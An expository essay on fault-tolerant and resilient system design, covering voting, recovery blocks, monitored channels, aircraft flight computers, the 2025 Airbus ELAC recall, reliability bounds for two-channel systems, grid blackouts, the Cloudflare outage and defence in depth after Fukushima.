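Stopping safely is easier than continuing to work. Bishop compared three versions under a majority vote with a pair that shuts down whenever its versions disagree, pessimistically assuming that all faulty versions give the same wrong answer. To be safe, the three need at least two fault-free versions, while the pair needs only one. If each version has a 90 per cent chance of being fault-free, the probability of being safe is about 97 per cent for the three and 99 per cent for the pair. However, the pair stops whenever just one version is wrong.

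Every output passes through the voter, so a fault in the voter defeats all the channels. A voter for on-off signals can be simple enough to check thoroughly, but voting on numbers is harder. Two correct programs may calculate slightly different values, so designers set a tolerance within which the values count as equal. If the tolerance is too narrow, the voter rejects good channels, and if it is too wide, errors get through.

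Voting can fail when a problem has several right answers. Bishop's example is a railway control system that can stop either of two trains to let the other pass. If the programs choose differently, a voter that decides each signal separately can produce a set of signals that none of them chose. The usual remedy is to make all the versions agree on a value at fixed points in the calculation, but this gives them a common structure, which may make them less diverse. Canada's CANDU reactors avoid the problem by using two diverse computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so nothing has to vote between them.

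### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell, a computer scientist at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, described the recovery block in 1975. It runs the versions one after another:

1. The program saves its current state.
2. It runs the primary version.
3. It applies an acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result passes, the program carries on.
5. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state, runs an alternate version and applies the test again.
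6. If every alternate fails, the block reports an error to the program that called it, which may have a recovery block of its own.

On Ariane 5, a recovery block around the faulty conversion could have caught the overflow and run an alternate that capped the value at 32,767. An alternate with the same unprotected conversion would have failed too.

A recovery block depends on its acceptance test to detect errors. Suppose a program sorts a list of numbers, and the test checks that the output is in ascending order and has the same total as the input. If the input is 4 and 1, the wrong output 2 and 3 passes, so the program uses it and the alternate never runs. A test that caught every error might have to repeat most of the calculation, and could then contain the same mistakes as the version it checks.

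The saved state must also be intact, and restoring it cannot undo anything the program has done outside the computer, such as opening a valve. A recovery block normally leaves the system working, but after a delay, so a control program with deadlines must allow time for both versions to run. Anderson and colleagues used recovery blocks in their 1985 experiment on the value of a second version.

### A complex channel with a simple monitor

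In a monitored channel, a complex program performs the function and a simpler one checks whether its behaviour is safe. When the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the complex program's output, so the function is lost instead of being performed wrongly. A machine with a safe state can then stop, but an aircraft needs another channel to take over.

The monitor can be simple because checking that a result is safe is often easier than calculating it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, advised designers to take the monitor's conditions directly from the safety case, the argument that the system as a whole is safe. They argued that critical software usually meets its detailed requirements, and that the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves.

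Littlewood and Rushby illustrated this with an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its four engines lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty or nearly so, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one the system judged healthier could not transmit, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate unit did detect the low fuel, but the warning system ignored that unit unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggested monitoring how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

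A monitor can also do harm by raising a false alarm. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. A monitor was designed to flag a faulty data connection if the measured roll rate exceeded 40 degrees per second, on the assumption that the aircraft could not roll that fast. When it did, the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the displays. The monitor had worked as specified, so designers need confidence in the choice of what to monitor as well as in the program that does it.

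### The flight computers of Airbus, Boeing and Orion

On the Airbus A320, computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. Each computer has a command half and a monitoring half that run different software, an arrangement Bishop calls a diverse self-checking pair. If the two halves disagree by more than a set amount, the computer shuts itself off and another takes over. Because the monitoring half calculates the command independently, it is closer to a second version than to a simple monitor.

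The A320 also has two kinds of computer that can move the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) normally do this, and spoiler and elevator computers, built with different processors and software, can take over. If all of these fail, the pilots can still control the rudder and the tailplane's angle mechanically.

The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each with three lanes. The lanes use different compilers and processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, but their programs are compiled from the same source code. In each computer, one lane sends commands while the other two check it, and the system takes the middle value from the three computers. A mistake in the shared source code would still affect every lane, so Boeing also relied on careful development and a direct mode. In this mode, the pilots' controls command the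 surfaces through simpler electronics that bypass the main computers.

Airbus therefore guards against programming mistakes mainly by running different programs, and Boeing by running one program with a simpler path that bypasses it. Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that the parts of Airbus's flight controls that used diversity had apparently never failed critically, despite very long service. That is good evidence that the design works, but it does not show how much diversity contributed.

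NASA used both kinds of protection on Orion, the spacecraft that carried four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. NASA's *Avionics and Software* reports that Orion's primary flight computers run more than 750,000 lines of code. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026) describes a system that ranks four computer modules in a fixed order of priority and uses the output of the first one that has not gone silent because of a fault. This works only if faulty modules go silent, which the failed unit on Ariane 5 did not.

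HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail* adds that the eight processors in these modules run in step, so a deviation is easy to spot. The memory keeps three copies of everything and corrects a single corrupted copy by a vote. None of this would help against a software fault common to all four modules, so Orion has separate backup flight software. A different team wrote this simplified version for different hardware and a different operating system. The Space Shuttle's backup computer, by contrast, was the same kind of machine as the other four.

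The crew could also take manual control at any time. New Space Economy's *NASA's Post Artemis II Mission Assessment* (2026) reports that the mission met its main flight goals. That supports the design as a whole, but one successful flight is little evidence of how well the backup would cope with a fault that disabled all four main modules.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia suddenly pitched down, injuring more than 100 passengers. Three units supplied the flight control computers with the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. One began to send brief false readings, or spikes. The computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

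The computers had a filter for this kind of error. Code7700's *Bit Flips*, which draws on the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, explains that when the filter detected a spike, it used an earlier good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted current readings again. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could therefore defeat it, because the second arrived just as the stored value expired. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, quotes the bureau's conclusion that this was a "design limitation" that mattered only in "a very rare and specific situation".

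The other two units were supplying good data throughout. If the computers had taken the middle of the three readings, they would have discarded a spike from one unit whatever its timing. The system had redundancy, but its rule for combining the readings was wrong. Airbus later redesigned the rule.

Littlewood and Rushby did not count the accident against software diversity, because the filter had no diverse backup. That is fair, but it limits what Airbus's good record can show, because an aircraft also depends on the parts without diversity. They noted that the processing of sensor data can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

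### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark pitched down without a command. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French air accident investigation agency BEA, adds that the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between elevator aileron computers (ELACs). JetBlue traced the fault to the second ELAC and replaced it, AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports.

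On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (Airbus, 2025), limited the weakness to one type of computer, the ELAC B, running software release L104. Earlier releases on the same hardware were not affected, nor was any software on the other type, the ELAC E. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

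The European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to return affected aircraft to the previous release, L103+, before their next flight. According to SIDC, about 6,000 aircraft were recalled. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 needed the change. The job took about three working hours. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, keeps the ban on L104 but allows later approved computers as well as L103+.

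The cause is less certain than the remedy. EASA's directive calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. SIDC found no solar particle storm on the day of the incident and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. The US investigation was still open in May 2026.

A single particle of radiation can flip a bit in any ordinary chip, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, but the software determines whether the flipped bit does any harm. A new software release can therefore make a computer vulnerable to radiation. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes working on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from another. Daniels suspects that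 the L104 release added a function without this kind of protection and without a cross-check by another channel, but stresses that this is a guess.

A bit flip normally affects one computer at a time, which is the kind of failure that redundancy handles best. The JetBlue aircraft had a second ELAC and did not lose control. But a self-checking computer must detect its own error before another can take over, and the elevators may move in the meantime. A vote on the final command can hide a single wrong output completely, which is one reason to prefer voting where even a few seconds of wrong output would be dangerous.

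Redundancy within each aircraft did not prevent the grounding either, because both ELACs ran the same release, which was in use on thousands of aircraft. Airlines had to change both computers. The unaffected ELAC E gave the fleet some diversity that no single aircraft had.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way to calculate the reliability of a complex channel paired with a simple one without assuming that they fail independently. Littlewood had worked on the safety assessment of Sizewell B, whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The hard-wired second system was simple enough that an assessor might reasonably believe it contained no design faults.

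Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can make the system safe. B is "perfect" if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however many demands it meets. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So the system's pfd is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
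2. B is either perfect or not, and this does not change from one demand to the next. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this demand.
3. The two events are independent, so the system's pfd is at most pA × pB.

If pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.01, the system's pfd is at most 0.000001. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so an assessor does not need to estimate the covariance of the two channels' failures.

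An assessor can estimate pA by testing down to about 0.0001. The evidence for pB would be B's simplicity, thorough analysis and, ideally, a computer-checked proof that B meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby considered pB values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but admitted that nobody had experience of estimating such a probability. If B fails a test during the final assessment, the assessor can no longer claim it is perfect, and the whole channel has to be replaced.

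The argument also depends on the two channels sharing almost nothing. If both work from the same mistaken requirement or false sensor reading, B can match its specification exactly and still fail with A. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, C, for the probability of such a shared fault, and assume that the system always fails when one exists. They suggested 0.00001 for C, in line with a British nuclear guideline on common-cause claims. In the example above, this raises the bound from 0.000001 to 0.000011. C then makes up about nine-tenths of the bound, so improving either channel would hardly lower it.

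Uncertainty about the two probabilities can also link them. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the project went well, with a pA of 0.00002 and a pB of 0.002, or badly, with a pA of 0.00018 and a pB of 0.018. The averages are still 0.0001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.00000164, 64 per cent higher than the product of the averages. Littlewood and Rushby meant C to absorb this effect too. They also cite a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that avoids the problem by using confidence levels. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that pA is below 0.0001 and 90 per cent sure that pB is below 0.0001 can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's pfd is below 0.00000001.

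The same reasoning applies to a monitored channel. Its rate of undetected failures is at most the complex channel's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for anything the two share. If that probability is 0.001, the first term is one thousandth of the complex channel's failure rate.

False alarms are harder to control because the monitor alone causes them. Where a false alarm could be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby thought the chance that the monitor could raise one might have to be as low as 0.000001, unless testing showed that false alarms would be rare. They considered a monitor suitable for the A340's fuel system, where a false alarm would only send the pilots to a checklist. On the A300, where a false alarm blanked the displays during a stall, they thought a monitor was probably the wrong solution and suggested a fault-tolerant data connection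 or extra data checks instead.

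## Resilient architectures: detecting, confining and recovering from faults

Diverse channels, recovery blocks and monitors make a single function more likely to work, but any of them can still fail. Designers of a resilient architecture therefore plan for the rest of the system to detect a failure, confine its effects, and restore service before the loss does serious harm.

### From detection to return to service

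Avižienis and colleagues describe fault tolerance as a chain that begins with detecting an error. For example, if a railway control centre has two servers that track the position of every train, and a memory chip in the active server starts to corrupt data, the first step is to detect the corrupted data.

1. Detection: each block of data carries a check code, and the server finds one that no longer matches.
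2. Confinement: the server stops sending positions, so no wrong one reaches the signals.
3. Error handling: the software replaces the corrupted data. In rollback, it reloads the positions it saved a second earlier. In roll-forward, it builds a new correct state, for example by polling every track sensor.
4. Isolation: if the error comes back, the software traces it to the chip and takes that server out of use.
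5. Reconfiguration: the second server takes over.
6. Return to service: the software records which server is now active, and the trains run normally. A technician replaces the chip later.

Rollback and roll-forward remove the error but leave the fault in place. That is enough for a transient fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation. It also helps with diagnosis, because an error that returns suggests that the fault is permanent.

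Some systems skip most of the chain by masking errors, for example by taking a vote among three channels. But masking also hides the loss of a channel, so the system carries on with two and the next failure may stop it. Avižienis and colleagues note that practical designs therefore usually combine masking with error detection.

The success of the whole chain depends on its coverage, the probability that recovery works when a fault has occurred. Suppose each server has a 0.01 chance of failing during some period, the two fail independently, and the coverage is c. The service is lost if the first server fails and either the switch to the second goes wrong or the second fails as well:

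P(service lost) = 0.01 × (1 − c) + 0.01 × c × 0.01

Suppose a server and its spare each fail independently with probability 0.01. Coverage is the probability that the system detects a failure and switches to the spare correctly. With perfect coverage, the probability of losing the service is 0.0001. It doubles to about 0.0002 at a coverage of 0.99 and reaches about 0.0011 at 0.9. At a coverage of 0.99, adding spares can't reduce it below 0.0001, which is the chance that the first server fails and the first switch goes wrong.

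Coverage can fall short because the recovery mechanism is itself faulty, or because components fail in ways the designers did not assume or fail together when the designers assumed they would not.

### Fault-containment regions and their leaks

A fault-containment region is a part of a system that keeps working correctly whatever fails outside it, and whose own faults cannot damage anything outside it. A computer with its own power supply, clock and electrically isolated connections can be one. This isolation stops damage from spreading, but a faulty computer can still send wrong values, so the computers that receive those values also have to check or vote on them.

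Regions that look separate on a diagram often share something:

- Power and cooling. Two computers on one supply can both fail in one surge.
- Clocks. All five of the Space Shuttle's flight computers depended on a common time signal.
- Memory. When two programs run on one processor, a fault in one can overwrite the other's data, including the saved state that the other needs for rollback.
- Configuration data. Machines in different cities may load the same settings file. Avižienis and colleagues class wrong settings as a type of fault in their own right, and note that people can introduce them while changing a system that is in use.

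A fault can also cross a boundary when a component sends conflicting information to its neighbours, which engineers call a Byzantine failure. This can happen without malice, as when a weak electrical signal halfway between 0 and 1 registers as 0 in one receiver and as 1 in another.

Suppose three computers, A, B and C, each measure a temperature, exchange readings, and use the middle value to decide whether to shut down a machine at 100 degrees. A measures 99 and B measures 101, but C is faulty and sends 90 to A and 110 to B. A now has 90, 99 and 101, so it uses 99 and votes to keep the machine running. B has 99, 101 and 110, so it uses 101 and votes to shut the machine down. Because the two working computers disagree, C's vote decides the outcome if the machine follows the majority.

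If a faulty computer C sends 90 to A and 110 to B, three computers cannot resolve the conflict by exchanging the values they received. A can tell B that C sent 90, but B cannot know whether A or C is at fault. With a fourth computer, D, the three healthy computers can tell one another what C sent them. They then have the same three reports and can apply the same rule to them, so they all use the same value for C. In general, tolerating f Byzantine failures takes 3f + 1 computers, or four for one failure and seven for two, unless messages carry signatures that a faulty computer cannot forge.

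Designers do not always assume the worst kind of failure. Avižienis and colleagues warn that doing so requires more redundancy and more complex mechanisms, which can make the system less dependable overall. Designers can instead build components that stop producing output when they fail, as Orion's computer modules are meant to, and then justify the claim that the components will do so.

### What fast recovery is worth

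Availability is the share of time for which a system delivers correct service. If MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to restore service, then

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

Availability is MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR), which equals 1 / (1 + MTTR/MTTF), so it depends only on the ratio of the two times. Recovering ten times faster therefore improves availability as much as failing ten times less often.

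| | MTTF | MTTR | Availability | Failures per year | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1,000 hours | 1 hour | 0.9990 | 8.8 | 8.8 hours |
| Recovers ten times faster | 1,000 hours | 6 minutes | 0.9999 | 8.8 | 53 minutes |
| Fails ten times less often | 10,000 hours | 1 hour | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 53 minutes |

Faster recovery is also easier to demonstrate than a longer MTTF. Engineers can cause a hundred failures in a test system and time each recovery. To be 95 per cent confident that a single machine has an MTTF of at least 10,000 hours, they would have to run it for about three and a half years without a failure.

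The formula measures only total downtime, though, so one ten-hour outage counts the same as 600 one-minute outages. That may be fair for a website, but if every failure crashes an aircraft, the system in the second row has ten times as many crashes as the one in the third. In such cases, recovery helps only if it finishes before a deadline. Flight 501 broke up about two seconds after losing its inertial units, so a one-minute restart would have been useless.

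MTTR also includes the time before anyone notices that service has stopped, which can be months for a standby protection system.

### Two blackouts

Electricity grids have all the elements of a resilient architecture. Control room staff watch for trouble, relays automatically disconnect lines and generators, and operators have plans for restarting the grid. Two large blackouts, 22 years apart, tested all three elements.

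On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The trouble began in the Ohio area of the utility FirstEnergy. Its control room lost its alarms at about 14:14, according to BTW Media, which draws on the official chronology, and its first 345-kilovolt line to touch a tree went out of service at 15:05. IT World Canada reported that the server running the alarm software failed at 14:41 and handed over automatically to a backup, which failed at 14:54. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm program moved to the backup while still stalled. The system had reconfigured itself without first handling the error, so it carried the error to the backup. Staff then restarted the first server and its diagnostics looked normal, but the alarms were still frozen and nobody checked with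 the operators.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with high voltage. Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Generators that absorb reactive power hold the voltage down. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that cut its output also absorbed less and let the voltage rise. Just before the blackout, the operators had damped two episodes of oscillation using methods that raised the voltage further.

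ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary from the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence of failures. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. Each loss of generation removed reactive power absorption, which raised the voltage and disconnected more plants. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and the whole system collapsed about five seconds later.

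#### Detection

Operators in Ohio had about an hour between the failure of the first of three high-voltage lines and the uncontrollable cascade, but they did not know they needed to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reported that the dead alarm left them unaware that the three lines were out, and that they "took no action" which might have contained the outage. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, objected in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to naming the alarm processor as a cause, and blamed the people and organisations responsible, for example for trimming trees. That is a fair answer to who should have prevented the blackout, but the missing alarms still explain why so much of that hour was wasted.

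Spain lost its last link to France 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected, so better alarms would have helped operators very little. Voltage stayed above 1.1 times its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the panel's final report reprinted by the blog gruizlegal (2026), and the European scheme for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have helped, but staff had to connect them by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest. The panel wants grid operators to automate them.

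#### Confinement

Spain's and Portugal's automatic defence plans worked as designed but did not stop the 2025 grid collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, explains that engineers had built the plans mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency and is remedied by disconnecting customers. In 2025 the main problem was high voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to make worse because lightly loaded lines run at higher voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had already concluded that its defence systems could not isolate an incident of this kind.

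The relays on the generators made matters worse. A relay that disconnects a solar plant at high voltage protects that plant and confines the fault at that scale. But each disconnection also removed something that was holding the grid's voltage down, which passed the problem to the next plant. A designer therefore has to choose which region a boundary should protect, and a choice that suits an equipment owner may be wrong for the grid.

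The failure did stop at a larger boundary. The alternating-current lines between Spain and France disconnected at 12:33:21, and the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance apart from a brief loss of supply in a small area of southern France. In 2003, most of New England separated from the failing area and kept its supply.

More of the existing kind of protection would not have prevented the Iberian blackout. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have lost synchronism even with significantly higher inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia.

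#### Restoration

Neighbouring grids that kept running supplied power for recovery. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that Spain first drew power through its links with France and Morocco, then used black starts, in which a power station starts without outside electricity. Portugal began with two black-start plants and later received support from Spain.

Operators needed both methods because several black starts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and they re-energised those regions from neighbouring ones. Voice communications also failed at some distributors and power stations. Even so, Portugal had its transmission grid back by 00:22 and Spain by about 04:00, whereas some parts of the United States waited four days for power after the 2003 blackout.

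Like other standby protections, black-start capability sits idle until it is needed, and the panel recommended testing it realistically every three years. It also asked for voice links that work for at least 24 hours without public telephone networks.

### One file on every machine

Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, has machines in many places, so a fire or hardware fault in one leaves the others working. Its network still failed worldwide on 18 November 2025. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

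Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. Its software uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a list of traits, called features, from a file. A database query produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network quickly because bots change tactics quickly. That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed the file, which normally held about 60 features, past a limit of 200.

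The newest version of Cloudflare's traffic software checked the number of features against the limit, but when it found too many, it crashed and returned an error to the customer's visitor. Something similar happened on Ariane 5, where the system also detected the fault and then shut down, as programmed. If each of Cloudflare's machines had kept using its previous file when the new one failed the check, visitors might have noticed nothing.

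An older version of the software, still in use for some customers, loaded the same bad file but failed differently. It gave every request a score of zero instead of crashing. That score marks a likely bot, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automatic test caught them three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the network sometimes received a good file and sometimes a bad one, and it recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence. They settled on the file as the trigger by 13:37 and had a good one in place at 14:30, so diagnosis took about 70 per cent of the three hours.

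After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour. Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off everywhere at once, and stop error reports from using up the machines' resources.

### Where diversity belongs

Diversity is expensive, and it often adds little protection inside a single fault-containment region, because an identical spare can take over from a broken chip and a restart can recover from many elusive software faults. It is more useful where one cause can get past a containment boundary, or can disable a function together with the means of restoring it.

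FirstEnergy's backup server ran the same alarm program in the same stalled state, so it could not detect that the alarms had stopped. A much simpler program on other equipment that sounded a buzzer whenever the alarm system had shown no sign of running for a few minutes would probably have helped more than a second server.

The same goes for the quantity that triggers a response. The Iberian defence plans responded to frequency, but the threat came through voltage. The panel proposed that the plans also react to fast voltage changes, which is what Preckshot called signal diversity. The new trigger would need a suitable action, such as connecting shunt reactors, because disconnecting customers would be the wrong response.

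Means of recovery should also differ from what they restore. CSN (2026), Spain's nuclear regulator, describes how the country's nuclear plants lost all outside power in the blackout and ran their safety systems on emergency diesel generators, which need nothing from the grid. The mixture of foreign links and black starts that Spain used to restore the grid worked on the same principle.

Updating machines at different times can be enough to confine a fault in a large fleet of similar machines. If Cloudflare had sent each new file to a few machines first and to the rest ten minutes later, most of the network would have kept the old file while the first group failed. This would have slowed the response to new bots, and ten minutes might be too short to expose a fault that takes hours to appear. Cloudflare's two versions of its traffic software gave less protection than this because both read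 the same file. Engineers did reduce the damage during the outage by moving some internal services to an older version.

Unplanned variation is different from deliberate diversity. Many Spanish generators had protection settings that departed from the rules, and some disconnected earlier than they should have. Despite the differences in settings, the early disconnections pushed the voltage towards the limits of the remaining plants. The panel recommended that grid operators check the settings against what the system needs, which in practice means making the plants more alike.

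## The argument for adding layers, premise by premise

The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout asked for new automatic protections, as investigators of large accidents usually do. The argument for adding a layer has four premises:

1. Every layer sometimes fails.
2. Whatever defeats one layer leaves the others working.
3. A new layer does not weaken the existing ones.
4. When a layer fails, someone notices and restores it.

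If all four premises are true, each new layer cuts the risk by a large factor. In the earlier nuclear example, a plant with a disturbance once in ten years and protections that each have a pfd of 0.01 would have an accident, on average, once in 1,000 years with one protection and once in 100,000 years with two.

### Every layer sometimes fails

Few engineers dispute this, but it is easy to overlook failures in which no part breaks. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

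Designers may also add a layer against a hazard they could have removed. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and prefer replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or simplifying the design. That is good advice where designers can follow it, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown whatever the design, so a reactor still needs layers.

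### What defeats one layer leaves the others working

On 11 March 2011 a very large earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, so the emergency diesel generators started, as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami some 14 metres high reached the plant, where the four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. The water flooded the generators. "They were drowned," an engineer from the IAEA says in the agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*. It also flooded some of the batteries meant to back them up. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

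The wave damaged nearly every level of defence. The design had assumed a much lower tsunami, so prevention failed first. Emergency cooling then lost its power. Staff had to manage the accident in the dark, with few instrument readings and with valves they could not operate from the control room. The off-site emergency centre also lost power and communications, and its staff eventually had to abandon it.

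One air-cooled generator at Unit 6, on slightly higher ground, kept running and helped to save Units 5 and 6. Two other air-cooled generators survived, but the water had ruined the switchboards they fed. The plant had some useful diversity but lost most of it because the electrical equipment stood too low. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the engineered systems held up remarkably well under loads beyond their design basis. The single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working after any one component fails, was inadequate because a plant that meets it can still lose all its safety systems to one flood.

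An IAEA mission to Japan concluded that the plant's defence in depth against tsunamis had been insufficient. Regulators kept the principle, and *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, treats it as still valid. The changes concerned how plants apply it.

Japan's new regulator required each layer to achieve its objective without relying on the others, so an owner cannot use good emergency cooling to justify weak severe-accident equipment. It also asked for better estimates of earthquakes and tsunamis, and for assessments of volcanoes, tornadoes and forest fires. Inagaki and Ohtani (2016), in *Concept of Defence-in-Depth Against External Events in Japan*, list what operators installed, including higher sea walls, watertight doors, air-cooled generators, and vehicle-mounted power supplies and pumps. The rules apply to both existing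 and new plants.

The IAEA had already strengthened its requirement for independent levels of defence in a design standard written before the accident. Its revision of that standard went further on independence, natural hazards larger than the site assessment predicts, and connections for mobile power and cooling. Unlike Japan, the IAEA accepts that it may not be practicable to apply every requirement to existing plants.

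Inagaki and Ohtani, who work for a safety institute set up by the Japanese nuclear industry, found that the new rules left defence in depth against natural hazards unclear. At a restarted plant they examined, designers had assumed the same earthquake and tsunami for the ordinary safety systems and for the severe-accident equipment behind them. The rules at that time required no extra margin for the severe-accident equipment, so a wave higher than the assumed one could threaten both. Designing that equipment to withstand a bigger wave than the ordinary systems would address this directly.

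#### Can anyone verify independence?

A designer who has dealt with every known shared cause of failure still has to persuade a regulator that few unknown ones remain. In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), the sociologist of technology Downer argues that nobody can do this to the degree that reliability calculations require. Downer starts from the American rule that a safety-critical part of an airliner may fail at most once in a billion hours. Manufacturers reach such figures by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts. Testing the parts together would check the multiplication, but Butler and Finelli showed that it would take far too long.

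Engineers usually rely on diversity instead, which means deciding which differences count. They might use wires of two thicknesses, or wires in one channel and something else in the other. Any list of differences is finite, and the channels may still share anything left off it. If makers test their engines against four-pound birds, engines of quite different designs will all suffer when they hit a twenty-pound swan. Separation is no easier to define. American and European regulators had an identically worded rule on separating the wiring of the Boeing 747-400, but the Europeans read it more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in certification.

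Airliners are nevertheless about as safe as regulators predict. Downer attributes this mainly to long service records, which remain relevant because regulators insist that new aircraft closely resemble old ones. A technology that changes faster, or has a shorter history, has no such record to correct its safety calculations. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that regulators cannot know the reliability of reactors in the way they know that of jetliners.

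This is a strong objection to the figure of once in 100,000 years, but only a weak reason not to build the second layer. Downer accepts that redundancy and diversity make systems safer. An assessor who doubts that two layers are independent can assume that one in ten failures of the first also disables the second, and claim a tenfold gain instead of a hundredfold one. That proportion needs checking for each hazard, since it was close to 100% for a tsunami of that height at Fukushima.

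### A new layer does not weaken the existing ones

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known case against this premise in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the Three Mile Island accident. As Dulac and colleagues explain, Perrow was concerned with systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. This means that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and that a disturbance spreads before operators understand it. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in such systems, and that extra safety devices add to the complexity that causes them.

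In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan broke this down into three mechanisms and warned against simply adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001.

#### Added complexity

An extra component can cause an accident of its own. Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, is the standard example. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that late in the design someone worried about molten fuel collecting at the bottom of the vessel and restarting the chain reaction. The designers added six metal guides to spread the fuel out, with zirconium liners to protect the guides from the heat. In October 1966 two liners came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up against the bottom of the core, where they blocked the coolant. Two fuel elements partly melted. The owners removed the guides because they decided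 the guides served no useful safety purpose.

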